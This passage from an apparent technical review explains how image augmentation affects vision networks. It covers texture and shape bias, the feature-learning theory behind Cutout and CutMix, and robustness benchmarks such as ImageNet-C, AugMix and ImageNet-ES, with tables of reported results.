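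Colour distortion, blur and noise had the opposite effect. They raised the shape bias to 25.8%, 25.2% and 30.7% respectively when each was added separately to random crops. All three disturb an object's surface more than its outline. Rotating images by multiples of 90 degrees made no difference. Hermann and colleagues then combined the helpful alterations and also tested the networks on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of the same 1,000 classes.

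| Training recipe (each row adds to the one above) | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| Crops that keep at least 64% of the image | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| Alterations on 75% of images instead of 50% | 55.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
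| Training for three times as long | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

The full recipe produced a network that relied more on shape than on texture, but it lowered ImageNet accuracy by 5.5 points. Colour distortion produced most of the gain on sketches without reducing ImageNet accuracy. The last two steps raised the shape bias by another 13.5 points without improving accuracy on sketches, so a higher shape bias is not always useful.

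The design of these networks does not force them to rely on texture more than shape. Hermann and colleagues trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images of a large letter made up of small copies of another letter. Both networks learned to identify the large letter at least as accurately as the small one.

### Later tests of texture bias

The test is still in use. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), for example, measures shape bias with the same formula. More recent work has questioned the test itself. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out that a ratio does not show how well a network recognises either cue. A network with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers has the same shape bias as one with 80% and 20%. The ratio can also rise only because the network has become worse at recognising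 texture.

This objection does not undermine Hermann and colleagues' main result, because they also reported shape and texture answers separately. Under their full recipe, ResNet-50's shape answers rose from 11.7% to 38.3%, while its texture answers fell from 48.4% to 23.3%. Random crops had a less uniform effect. In Inception-ResNet v2, another convolutional network, they reduced shape answers from 19.8% to 15.1% but left texture answers almost unchanged.

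Many of the combined images are also hard for people to interpret. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to name the shape or the texture in them. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the participants scored 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures. With a new set of images that each show only one cue, the scores were 0.98 for shapes and 0.80 for textures.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed one cue at a time from ordinary photographs instead of combining two conflicting cues in one image. They weakened texture by smoothing surfaces while keeping edges, and destroyed shape by cutting each image into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A 3 × 3 grid breaks up the overall outline, and a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up parts such as a head or a wheel.

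| Cue removed | Accuracy kept by ResNet-50 with basic augmentation |
|---|---|
| Texture | 80% |
| Overall shape | 83% |
| Local shape | 28% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, but their comparison is uneven. By their own measures, smoothing of this kind left about half of the texture, while shuffling a 6 × 6 grid left less than a fifth of the shape. Removing more of the texture would probably have lowered accuracy further. The strong dependence on small parts is still plausible and is what one would expect from training on tight crops.

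Training greatly changed how much networks depended on local shape. A ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62% of its accuracy when researchers destroyed local shape, while people kept 76%. The recipe included stronger augmentation, but also other regularisation and longer training, so the experiment doesn't show how much augmentation contributed.

It is also unclear whether reducing texture bias makes networks more reliable. *BiasBed* (2022) used statistical tests to compare several methods designed to reduce it. On datasets that truly differed from the training data, none was significantly better than ordinary training. The gain on sketches that Hermann and colleagues found may therefore be limited to tests that remove texture.

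### How an alteration changes which features a network learns

Crops and blur may push a network towards different cues because they change how easy each cue is to learn. Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar (2022), in *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation*, explain this with a network that learns to detect cows:

1. Most photographs of cows also show grass, so the network can lower its loss quickly by detecting grass.
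2. A few photographs don't fit this rule, such as a cow in a desert. The network can memorise these by their individual details.
3. The loss is now low and the gradient small, so the network has little reason to learn what a cow looks like.
4. Blurring the images changes this. Without colour, grass is mostly a fine pattern, which blurring weakens, while the cow's outline survives. The cow then becomes the easier cue.

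If nearly all the cows in the training images face right, the network may learn to detect cows facing right and memorise the few facing left. Mirroring can help by making both directions equally common.

Shen and colleagues proved a version of the second case for a small convolutional network. In their model, every image contains one useful feature and one patch of strong random noise. At the start of training, the network learns a feature at a speed proportional to ρ, the share of images that contain it. It memorises the noise in a single image at a speed proportional to S/n, where n is the number of images and S depends on the strength of the noise. Constants aside, the network learns the feature only if

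ρ > S/n

Otherwise it memorises the images with that feature first, and their gradients fade before it has learned anything general from them.

Suppose there are 1,000 images, S is 50, and 98% of the animals face right. The network memorises noise at speed 50/1,000 = 0.05. It learns the right-facing feature at speed 0.98 but the left-facing one at only 0.02, so it memorises the 20 images of left-facing animals and does no better than guessing on new ones. If the program adds a mirror image of every photograph, there are 2,000 images, and the network learns each feature at speed 0.5. The speed for noise falls to 50/2,000 = 0.025, so the network learns both features before it memorises anything.

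The proof covers a network with two layers, trained until it first fits all its training images. It doesn't rule out that longer training would also teach the rare feature. The account of grass extends the proof informally, and Shen and colleagues tested this extension by experiment. They added a row of random pixels to CIFAR-10 training pictures of cats and dogs, in the upper half for cats and the lower half for dogs. The test pictures had no such row, so a network that relied on it would fail.

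Moving only this row up or down by up to two pixels in each pass through the data improved test accuracy. The row stayed in its half of the picture, so it still identified the class perfectly, and the animals did not move. Accuracy therefore improved because the misleading cue had become harder to learn, not because the network had gained any invariance that would help it with cats or dogs. Ordinary random crops could raise accuracy further, presumably because they also shifted the useful features.

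### Rare features, Cutout and CutMix

Oh and Yun (2024), in *Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning*, extended this analysis to Cutout and CutMix. Their model has common, rare and extremely rare features. Each image consists of a few patches: one with a feature, one with strong noise and the rest with weak noise. A network trained without augmentation learns the features and memorises the noise in this order, from fastest to slowest: common features, strong noise, rare features, weak noise, extremely rare features.

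Ordinary training learns the common features and memorises the strong noise in images that lack them. Cutout removes the patch with strong noise from some copies, and on these copies the network learns the rare features before it can memorise the weak noise. It still learns extremely rare features too slowly, because Cutout can't remove all the patches with weak noise at once.

In CutMix, the label of a combined image depends only on how many patches come from each original, not on which ones. Oh and Yun proved that the loss is lowest when every patch of an image contributes equally to the output. To reach that minimum, the network has to respond to a patch that contains a feature, even if the feature is rare.

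In one of their numerical tests, 80% of the images had a common feature, 15% a rare one and 5% an extremely rare one. If the network guesses whenever it has not learned the feature, these shares give the following accuracies:

| Training method | Features learned | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | common | 80% + ½ · 20% = 90% |
| Cutout | common and rare | 95% + ½ · 5% = 97.5% |
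| CutMix | all | nearly 100% |

The order agrees with the ImageNet results of Yun and colleagues, where CutMix had a lower error than Cutout. But the proof is for a network with only two neurons. With equal contributions, the network also memorises the noise in every patch, which Oh and Yun note could reduce accuracy on real images.

Larger networks also change more under methods that combine two images. Iceland and Kanan (2023), in *Understanding the Benefits of Image Augmentations*, compared the layer-by-layer responses of networks trained with and without augmentation. CutMix reduced the similarity between these responses by 15.6% in ResNet-56, and mixup reduced it by 16.9% in ResNet-18, but mixup hardly changed ResNet-50. In networks already trained on ImageNet, augmentation mostly altered the later layers, probably because the early ones had already learned general features.

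A large change to a network's layers does not necessarily make it more accurate. The ResNet-18 that mixup changed so much labelled only 49.8% of its test images correctly, while the networks trained with other alterations labelled 70% to 73% correctly. Mirroring changed the layers very little and gave some of the highest accuracies. Iceland and Kanan trained only one network for each combination, so small differences may be due to chance.

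### Spider webs and polka dots

Augmentation can also make a misleading cue easier to learn. Shah, Park and colleagues (2022) developed *ModelDiff*, a way to find such cues without guessing them in advance. They train many networks on random parts of the training set and estimate how much each training image affects the prediction for each test image. They do this once with augmentation and once without, then look for groups of test images whose predictions depend on different training images in the two cases. A person inspects each group, guesses what its images have in common and adds that feature to other images to check the guess.

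Shah and colleagues applied the method to ResNet-18 networks trained on Living17, a set of animal pictures from ImageNet. Random resized crops and mirroring raised average accuracy from 81% to 89%. One of the groups consisted of spiders on webs. When the researchers laid a faint web pattern over random images, networks trained with augmentation became more than 10 percentage points more confident, on average, that the picture showed a spider, compared with about 1 point for networks trained without it. Faint yellow polka dots raised confidence in the label "salamander" by 14 points with augmentation and 2 points without.

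Tight crops are a likely cause. A crop from the edge of a spider photograph may contain only web but still have the label "spider", and a crop from the middle of a salamander may show only spotted skin. The web is a background object and the spots are a texture, but both remain visible when most of the animal is cropped out. The networks trained with augmentation were still much more accurate on ordinary test images. Webs and spots usually do appear with the right animals in those images, so accuracy on them does not reveal this kind of dependence.

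### Does invariance carry over to other classes?

Shen and colleagues argue that mirroring teaches a network to recognise cows facing either way, not to ignore direction in all images. If so, a network that learns to ignore an alteration in some classes may not ignore it in others. *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?* (Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) tested this on Kuzushiji-49, a set of handwritten Japanese characters in 49 classes. The researchers removed images until the largest class had 4,828 and the smallest had 5, then rotated each image once by a random angle. Rotation affects every character in the same way, so a network could in principle learn to handle it from the large classes and use what it learned on the small ones.

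The researchers measured how much the network's probabilities changed when they rotated a test image. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities before and after,

D = Σⱼ pⱼ · log(pⱼ/qⱼ)

which is 0 when nothing changes. If two characters have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 before the rotation and 0.6 and 0.4 after it, D is about 0.23.

The probabilities changed more for smaller classes. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the brightness of the background or the thickness of the strokes. The pattern held even when every class had the same number of original characters and the larger classes differed only in having more altered versions of them. The small classes mainly lacked variety in the alterations. Showing their images more often during training helped somewhat, but it couldn't supply rotations that were missing from the data.

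Some invariance can carry over to classes that were not altered in training. Hermann and colleagues describe an experiment by Hosseini and colleagues in which a network trained on photographic negatives of most classes also recognised negatives of a class it had seen only in normal form. Making a negative is a single fixed change, so it may be easier to generalise than rotation by any angle.

Engineers who know which alteration matters can apply it to every class, as ordinary augmentation does. For cases where they don't know, Zhou and colleagues trained an image-generating network to learn the variations in the dataset and apply them to images from small classes. On the characters with varying backgrounds, this raised average accuracy per class from 42.2% to 50.0%. On a set of German traffic signs, it raised the best earlier result from 77.3% to 81.4%. It brought no gain on iNaturalist,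 perhaps because the generating network could not preserve what distinguishes that dataset's thousands of classes. On small sets of everyday photographs, RandAugment often worked as well or better.

### Learning without labels

Invariance also matters when engineers train a network on one task and then use it for another. In experiments with synthetic images, *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning* (2024) found that having the right invariances for the new task mattered more than the number of training images, the network's design or how closely the classes were related.

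Self-supervised learning trains networks for later tasks without labels. A common form makes two altered views of each photograph and trains the network to give them similar embeddings. The augmentation policy then partly replaces the labels, because it defines which pictures count as the same. If one view of a horse is brown and the other grey, the network learns to ignore colour.

The alterations also block shortcuts. Two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, so a network could match them by colour without recognising any objects. Changing the colours of each crop separately prevents this. In earlier experiments on ImageNet, the self-supervised methods SimCLR and BYOL lost 27.6 and 13.1 points of accuracy when researchers removed every alteration except random resized crops. Many researchers concluded that self-supervised learning depends on teaching invariance.

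Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues (2024), in *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning*, tested this with DINOv2, a more recent method that trains vision transformers. In DINOv2, a "student" network learns to match the output of a "teacher" network on another view of the same photograph, and the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. The student also has to fill in hidden patches. Moutakanni and colleagues compared four ways of making the views:

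- Original: random resized crops, with separate random changes of colour, blur and mirroring for each view.
- Shared: the same alterations, but with identical colour, blur and mirroring for all views of a photograph.
- Crop and resize: random resized crops only.
- Crop: pieces of fixed size, cut out without random resizing.

In the shared setting, both views of an image have the same colour change. This setting is key to the experiment because it gives the network as much variety as the original one without training it to ignore colour. The table shows how similar the embeddings of altered versions of an image were, where 1 means identical direction. It also gives accuracy on ImageNet after training on 142 million photographs. To measure accuracy, the researchers kept the network fixed and trained only a final layer with labels.

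| Setting | Similarity of altered versions | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.69 | 84.4% |
| Shared | 0.64 | 84.0% |
| Crop and resize | 0.58 | 83.5% |
| Crop | 0.56 | 83.4% |

The shared setting was 1.3 points less accurate than the original when the networks trained on the 1,000-class ImageNet set, but only 0.4 points less when they trained on 142 million photographs. On the smaller set, removing the colour changes, blur and mirroring altogether lowered accuracy much more than sharing them did. Moutakanni and colleagues conclude that augmentation helps self-supervised learning mainly by adding variety, as it does in training with labels, and that enough real photographs can replace most of the augmentation.

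Even the simplest setting uses crops and hidden patches, so the network still has to match parts of an image with the rest, and the results don't show that self-supervised learning works without augmentation. The gap between the original setting and the better of the two crop-only settings grew with network size, from 0.6 points for the smallest network to 1.5 for the largest. The researchers tested only one method, and the result depended on careful tuning. A network that used only random resized crops reached 49.6% on ImageNet with training settings chosen for larger datasets, and 78.7% with settings chosen for ImageNet.

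On other kinds of images, fewer alterations sometimes worked better. Replacing the original alterations with simple crops raised the score on one set of chest X-rays from 80.0 to 82.5, but lowered it on company logos from 80.1 to 76.9. On traffic signs, removing colour changes, blur and mirroring lowered the score from 80.3 to 76.3, but also removing random resizing raised it to 85.1.

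## Robustness to noise, weather and lighting

A camera on a car photographs traffic signs in fog, at dusk and while shaking, but few training sets contain many such images. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C, the test sets that most researchers use to measure how well networks perform on corrupted images. Augmentation has greatly improved scores on both. It is less clear whether it helps networks handle corruption in general, or only corruption that resembles the alterations used in training.

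### The corruption benchmarks

ImageNet-C consists of ImageNet's validation images with 15 kinds of corruption, which fall into four groups:

| Group | Corruptions | What they imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | low light, the random arrival of photons, bit errors |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | poor focus, a frosted window, a camera moving sideways or towards the object |
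| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness | falling snow, ice on the lens, fog, changing daylight |
| Digital | contrast, elastic, pixelation, JPEG | flat or harsh lighting, stretched regions, an enlarged small image, file compression |

A program applies each of the 15 corruptions at five strengths, which gives 75 damaged versions of every image. CIFAR-10-C applies the same corruptions to the CIFAR-10 test images. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these corruptions because they want to measure how networks cope with damage that was not in their training data. Earlier experiments had shown that training on one kind of blur does not protect a network against other kinds.

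On CIFAR-10-C, the score is simply the average error over all 75 versions. On ImageNet-C, researchers usually compare a network's errors with those of AlexNet, because some corruptions are much harder than others. If E(s, c) is the error rate for corruption c at strength s, the corruption error is

CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c)

Suppose a network's error rates in fog are 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% at the five strengths, which add up to 200%. If AlexNet's add up to 350%, the network's corruption error for fog is 200/350, or 57%. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the corruption errors for all 15 corruptions. AlexNet's mCE is 100% by definition, and lower is better.

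ResNet-50 had a mean corruption error (mCE) of 76.7, with 57 for brightness and 89 for frosted glass. But it also made fewer errors than AlexNet on clean images (23.9% against 43.5%). When Hendrycks and Dietterich compared only how much corruption raised each network's error rate above its clean error, they found almost no progress from AlexNet to ResNet. An average can also hide losses on single corruptions. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021), Saikia, Schmid and Brox added a smoothing penalty that helped against noise but worsened results in fog and at altered brightness and contrast.

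### AugMix

AugMix, which Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) introduced in *AugMix*, was one of the first augmentation policies designed for corruptions. Strong policies often apply several operations in a row, and the picture can soon become unrecognisable. AugMix keeps the variety but limits the damage by blending. For each training photograph x, the program takes these steps:

1. It picks one to three operations at random, such as a rotation or a shift, and applies them to the photograph one after another, at random strengths.
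2. It does this three times, always starting from the original, which gives three altered pictures c₁(x), c₂(x) and c₃(x).
3. It blends the three pixel by pixel, using random weights that add up to 1: x_aug = w₁c₁(x) + w₂c₂(x) + w₃c₃(x).
4. It blends the result with the original in a random proportion m: x_mix = m·x + (1 − m)·x_aug.
5. It repeats all this to make a second blended version.

Unlike Mixup, which blends different photographs, AugMix blends only versions of the same photograph, so a photograph of a horse blended with a tilted copy of itself still shows a horse.

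The network then processes the original and the two blended versions, and gives three lists of probabilities, p₀, p₁ and p₂. The loss is

ℓ(p₀, y) + λ · JS(p₀, p₁, p₂)

The first term is the ordinary loss on the original photograph. The second is the consistency loss, which penalises differences between the three outputs. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the three outputs from their mean, M = (p₀ + p₁ + p₂)/3. It is zero when the outputs agree. If the network gives "horse" a probability of 0.9 for the original and 0.6 for each blended version, and the rest goes to "truck", the mean is 0.7 for "horse" and 0.3 for "truck", and JS is about 0.05.

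The label y appears only in the first term, so the network is trained to produce similar outputs for a blended version and the original, without having to classify the blended version as "horse". One badly damaged copy cannot dominate the training, because JS for three outputs never exceeds log 3, or about 1.1.

To respect the rule about test corruptions, Hendrycks and colleagues left out all noise and blur, as well as changes of brightness, contrast, colour and sharpness. On CIFAR-10-C, the average error of four networks fell from 29.0% with standard augmentation to 12.5% with AugMix. Mixup reached 23.5%, and AutoAugment, without its overlapping operations, 26.0%. Cutout and CutMix were slightly worse than standard augmentation, at 30.2% and 30.3%, although both improve clean accuracy. A further experiment with one network separated the parts of AugMix:

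| Training method | Error on CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|
| Standard augmentation | 26.9% |
| One random chain of operations | 17.0% |
| One random chain, with consistency loss | 14.7% |
| Blended chains | 13.1% |
| Blended chains, with consistency loss (AugMix) | 11.2% |

The random operations alone account for almost two thirds of the gain. On ImageNet, AugMix lowered ResNet-50's mean corruption error (mCE) from 80.6 to 68.4 and its clean error from 23.9% to 22.4%. When Hendrycks and colleagues also trained on photographs repainted in other styles, the mCE fell further, to 64.9, but the clean error rose to 25.2%.

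The starting point of 80.6 is higher than the 76.7 that Hendrycks and Dietterich reported for the same kind of network with the same clean error. The difference may come from training or from details of the test, such as whether the researchers load the damaged images from compressed files, so figures from different papers are hard to compare.

### Similarity between training alterations and corruptions

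AugMix blends shifted copies of a photograph, and the result can look a lot like motion blur, even though AugMix uses no blur. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, asked how much of the progress came from such resemblances. They first trained networks on CIFAR-10 with one type of operation each, blended as in AugMix, and tested them on motion blur. Geometric operations such as shifts helped a lot, and colour operations did not help at all.

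To study this more widely, they needed a measure of similarity between alterations. Comparing pixels would not work, since two patterns of random noise look alike to a person and differ at almost every pixel. Mintun and colleagues therefore used f̂(x), the numbers that an ordinarily trained network computes for an image x in its last hidden layer. They described an alteration t by the average change that it causes in these numbers:

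f(t) = E_x[f̂(t(x)) − f̂(x)]

An augmentation policy can produce many alterations, so they drew a large sample A from it and took the one closest to the corruption. This gives the minimal sample distance between a policy p_a and a corruption p_c:

d(p_a, p_c) = min over a in A of ‖f(a) − E_c[f(c)]‖

where E_c is the average over random instances of the corruption. As an illustration with only two features, let motion blur lie at (2, 0) and let a policy produce three alterations, at (0, 3), (0, 1) and (1.8, 0.1). The third is only about 0.2 away from motion blur, so the minimal sample distance is 0.2. The average of the three lies at about (0.6, 1.4), almost 2 away.

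Mintun and colleagues measured the distance to the closest training alteration instead of the average one because a network needs only a few relevant examples. They trained networks on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur and tested them on impulse noise. The error stayed low until the share of noisy training images was close to zero, while the distance to the average alteration grew steadily as that share fell.

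They then took nine common operations, five geometric and four for colour, and formed every possible subset, giving 2⁹ = 512 policies. They trained a network with each policy, tested it on CIFAR-10-C, and estimated the policy's distance to each corruption using 100,000 sampled alterations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that ordering the policies by distance also orders them by error.

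Individual operations show the same effect as the correlation across policies, which alone could have other causes. Solarising, which inverts an image's brighter pixels, brought policies closer to impulse noise and lowered the error on it, but did little for motion blur. Horizontal shifts helped with motion blur but did little for impulse noise. Published policies also fit the pattern. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to a random square of each training image, was close to the noise corruptions and to frosted glass, which the benchmark imitates by shuffling nearby pixels.

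Brightness was an exception, with only a weak correlation, so the distance measure is least useful for lighting. Mintun and colleagues suggest that their features represent brightness poorly because it is a single simple property that varies a lot between ordinary photographs. For AutoAugment, the distance also failed to predict the error in fog.

### ImageNet-C-bar

If similarity explains the gains, they should shrink on corruptions that resemble neither the benchmark nor the policies tuned on it. Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new corruptions and kept the ten that were furthest from ImageNet-C in their feature space. They chose the strengths so that a network trained with standard augmentation performed about equally well on the new set and ImageNet-C, and they fixed the selection before testing any other policy. The resulting benchmark, ImageNet-C-bar, includes bright sparkles, wave patterns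 and checkerboards that hide parts of the picture.

The table gives plain error rates for ResNet-50. The last column is the improvement over standard augmentation on the new set, divided by the improvement on the old set.

| Augmentation | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C-bar | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 65% |
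| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 13% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60% |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 58% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 55% |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix performed equally well on the old set, but Patch Gaussian lost nearly all its advantage on the new one. A policy built around one kind of damage evidently protects against little else. The broader policies kept more than half their gains, so some of their robustness was general.

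Even those gains were uneven. DeepAugment with AugMix lowered the error on one wave pattern from 79% to 48%, but on dark sparkles only from 76.7% to 74.3%. Without two of the ten corruptions, AutoAugment would have scored 57.3%, almost the same as standard augmentation at 57.4%. Mintun and colleagues compare this to ordinary machine learning with a tiny dataset, where about ten training operations serve as the training examples and 15 corruptions as the test examples. Researchers who tune a policy on ImageNet-C therefore need a second set of corruptions to check it.

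They also found reasons to expect some protection against unknown damage. A simple operation helps with every corruption that resembles it, including complicated ones. Adding operations that do not resemble a corruption does little harm, as long as the policy still includes one that does. A broad policy is therefore the better choice when an engineer does not know what damage to expect.

### Photographs at different exposures

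Brightness is the easiest corruption in ImageNet-C, and AugMix lowered the corruption error on brightness from 65 to 58 without training on brightness changes. But the benchmark brightens finished image files, so it doesn't reproduce the extra noise and lost detail of a badly exposed photograph.

Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, therefore took new photographs. They showed 2,000 ImageNet pictures from 200 classes on a screen in a dark room and photographed each one many times, with the ceiling lamps on or off. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 photographs. In the test part, the camera used 27 combinations of three settings:

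- ISO, which sets how strongly the camera amplifies its signal, at 250, 2,000 or 16,000
- shutter time, at 1/4, 1/60 or 1/1,000 of a second
- aperture, the size of the lens opening, at f/5, f/9 or f/16

The brightest combination makes a scene about 160,000 times as bright as the darkest, a range of 17 stops. Many of the pictures are almost black or almost white.

Baek and colleagues then fine-tuned ResNet-50 (trained the finished network a little further) using different kinds of image alteration. In half of the runs, they replaced half of the training pictures with photographs from the other part of ImageNet-ES.

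| Alterations in fine-tuning | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on ImageNet-C | Accuracy on ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops and mirroring | 85.8% | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| The same, with simple colour changes | 85.8% | 51.7% | 50.4% |
| The same, with AugMix and DeepAugment | 85.5% | 57.4% | 49.1% |
| Crops, mirroring and real exposures | 86.0% | 51.8% | 55.8% |
| All of these | 84.0% | 57.9% | 53.7% |

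AugMix and DeepAugment raised accuracy by almost 6 points on the simulated corruptions and lowered it by about 1 point on the real photographs. Training on real exposures had nearly the opposite effect. Both results fit the idea that networks mainly learn to handle images like the ones they trained on. However, the training photographs came from the same camera and screen as the test photographs, so the networks may have partly adapted to that studio setup. The networks were also fine-tuned on versions of only 1,000 pictures, which may be too few for strong augmentation to help.

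A second comparison in the same work gave the opposite result. A published ResNet-50 trained throughout with AugMix and DeepAugment scored 61.4% over the 27 settings, while an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 50.2%. With the camera on automatic exposure, the figures were 53.3% and 32.2%. Baek and colleagues list the augmented network as trained on the larger ImageNet collection, so the extra data may explain part of its lead.

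A screen also gives off its own light, whereas most real objects only reflect the light around them (*Measurement Plasticity*, 2025). For ImageNet-ES Diverse, Baek, Han and colleagues photographed 1,000 printed pictures under six lighting conditions (*Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, 2025). On automatic exposure, the ordinary ResNet-50 recognised 17.6% of them and the augmented one 36.2%, although both had scored about 86% on the original files.

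### Lighting or lost detail?

A photograph of a small print loses fine detail as well as light. In *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks* (November 2026), Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues reprinted 20 of the pictures at two sizes, one typically about 2 centimetres wide and the other 13 centimetres wide. They photographed both sizes with and without the lens zoomed in, using the same five levels of light each time.

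| Photographs | Automatic exposure, ordinary / augmented | Average of 27 settings, ordinary / augmented |
|---|---|---|
| Original ImageNet-ES Diverse | 11.7% / 26.0% | 10.2% / 21.0% |
| Small prints | 20.0% / 64.3% | 14.8% / 33.1% |
| Small prints, zoomed in | 30.0% / 61.0% | 16.6% / 40.3% |
| Large prints | 70.0% / 71.0% | 39.8% / 48.3% |
| Large prints, zoomed in | 71.3% / 71.7% | 41.0% / 49.5% |

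With automatic exposure, the augmented network was 44 points ahead on small prints but only 1 point ahead on large ones. Its advantage there seems to come from handling lost detail, which resembles the blur and pixelation in ImageNet-C, and very little from handling changes in light. Across the 27 manual settings, where many pictures are far too dark or too bright, it was still 8 or 9 points ahead on large prints. So augmentation probably helps with bad exposures too, though some of this advantage may come from resistance to the grain that a high ISO produces.

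Each figure for the new prints is based on 20 pictures. Yuan and colleagues also photographed four scale models (two cars, a dog and a frog) under three kinds of light. The ordinary network recognised them in 6 of the 12 cases, and the one trained with augmentation in 8.

Engineers can also adjust the camera instead of the network. Lens, which Baek and colleagues proposed together with the printed pictures, takes several exposures and keeps the one on which the network is most confident. It raised the ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy from 17.6% to 43.3%, more than augmentation did, and the augmented one's from 36.2% to 65.1%. Yuan and colleagues could not reproduce this advantage. Averaged over 12 networks, Lens was slightly worse than automatic exposure on all their new prints. But choosing the best of the 27 settings for each picture with hindsight would have given 79% to 96%, so better camera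 control could still help a great deal.

### Stylised synthetic images

The best recent results on small images come from combining several kinds of augmentation. In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025), Siedel, Regmi and colleagues replace about half of the training photographs with generated pictures, and repaint many of the pictures in the style of a randomly chosen painting. In earlier work, training on stylised pictures helped networks rely less on texture.

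To repaint a picture, a network first computes its features. For each feature, the program then replaces the average and the spread across the picture with those of the painting:

c′ = σ(s) · (c − μ(c))/σ(c) + μ(s)

Here c is a feature value in the horse picture, s stands for the painting, μ is the mean and σ is the standard deviation. If a feature has mean 4 and standard deviation 2 in the horse picture, and mean 10 and standard deviation 1 in the painting, a value of 6 becomes 1 · (6 − 4)/2 + 10 = 11. A second network turns the new features back into a picture of the horse with its original outline and the surface of the painting.

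The repainted pictures score much worse than the generator's originals on the usual measure of image quality, but they are better for training. Siedel and colleagues think generated pictures have convincing shapes but flawed textures, and that repainting removes the flaws. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-100, and its final row adds noise, random erasing and much longer training.

| Training method | Clean | CIFAR-100-C | CIFAR-100-C-bar |
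|---|---|---|---|
| Standard augmentation | 77.4% | 48.1% | 46.7% |
| AugMix | 78.8% | 63.0% | 58.3% |
| TrivialAugment | 81.9% | 65.0% | 58.6% |
| Stylised and synthetic images, TrivialAugment | 82.4% | 71.1% | 61.6% |
| The same, with additions | 83.1% | 74.9% | 64.3% |

TrivialAugment alone gives most of the improvement and takes almost no extra computation, whereas repainting makes training two to three times slower. TrivialAugment also changes brightness and contrast, so this comparison keeps test corruptions out of training less strictly than the original AugMix experiments did.

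The difference that Mintun and colleagues found in 2021 remains. Accuracy on the two corrupted sets differs by more than 10 points with the best method, compared with less than 2 points with standard augmentation.

The same approach reached 93.5% on CIFAR-10-C and 97.0% on clean images. NoisyMix was then the highest entry on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, for both CIFAR-10-C (92.8%) and CIFAR-100-C (72.1%). It combines AugMix with noise and with mixup inside the network's layers. On a small-image version of ImageNet with 200 classes, the stylised method reached about 50%, against 41% for NoisyMix. So common corruptions now lower a good network's accuracy by only a few points on CIFAR-10, but they remain a serious problem when there are more classes.

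### Keeping the stable filters

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, measured the robustness of each feature inside a network by dividing the change a corruption causes in the feature by the change it causes in the image. In ResNet-18, the share of stable features, those with a low ratio, fell from layer to layer. The researchers then switched off half of the filters in the first layer and refitted the final layer on clean images. Corruption reduced accuracy less when they kept the stable half.

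Their training method uses this. Between passes through the data, a program finds filters that respond alike to clean and corrupted images, and replaces less stable filters with flipped or rearranged copies of the stable ones. The method doesn't slow down the finished network. The table gives the mCE for ResNet-50 with and without the method.

| Augmentation | ImageNet-C, without / with | ImageNet-C-bar, without / with |
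|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.7 / 72.4 | 79.4 / 78.2 |
| AugMix | 72.8 / 68.1 | 74.8 / 75.4 |
| TrivialAugment | 70.3 / 67.7 | 75.5 / 75.7 |
| Mixup | 71.7 / 68.1 | 71.4 / 71.1 |

Selecting filters improved every score on ImageNet-C but made little difference on ImageNet-C-bar, and it lowered accuracy on clean images by 1 to 2 points. The method's gains still seem to depend on how closely the test corruptions resemble the altered training images.

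Without it, AugMix lowered the mCE by 3.9 on the old set and 4.6 on the new one, and mixup by 5.0 and 8.0. Only TrivialAugment gained less on the new set than on the old one. So a policy's gains don't always shrink on unfamiliar corruptions, and mixup may do well because it imitates no particular kind of damage. But AugMix's gain on ImageNet-C is only a third of the gain in the original experiments, so Yang and colleagues may have used a weaker form of AugMix.

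### How far very large training sets replace augmentation

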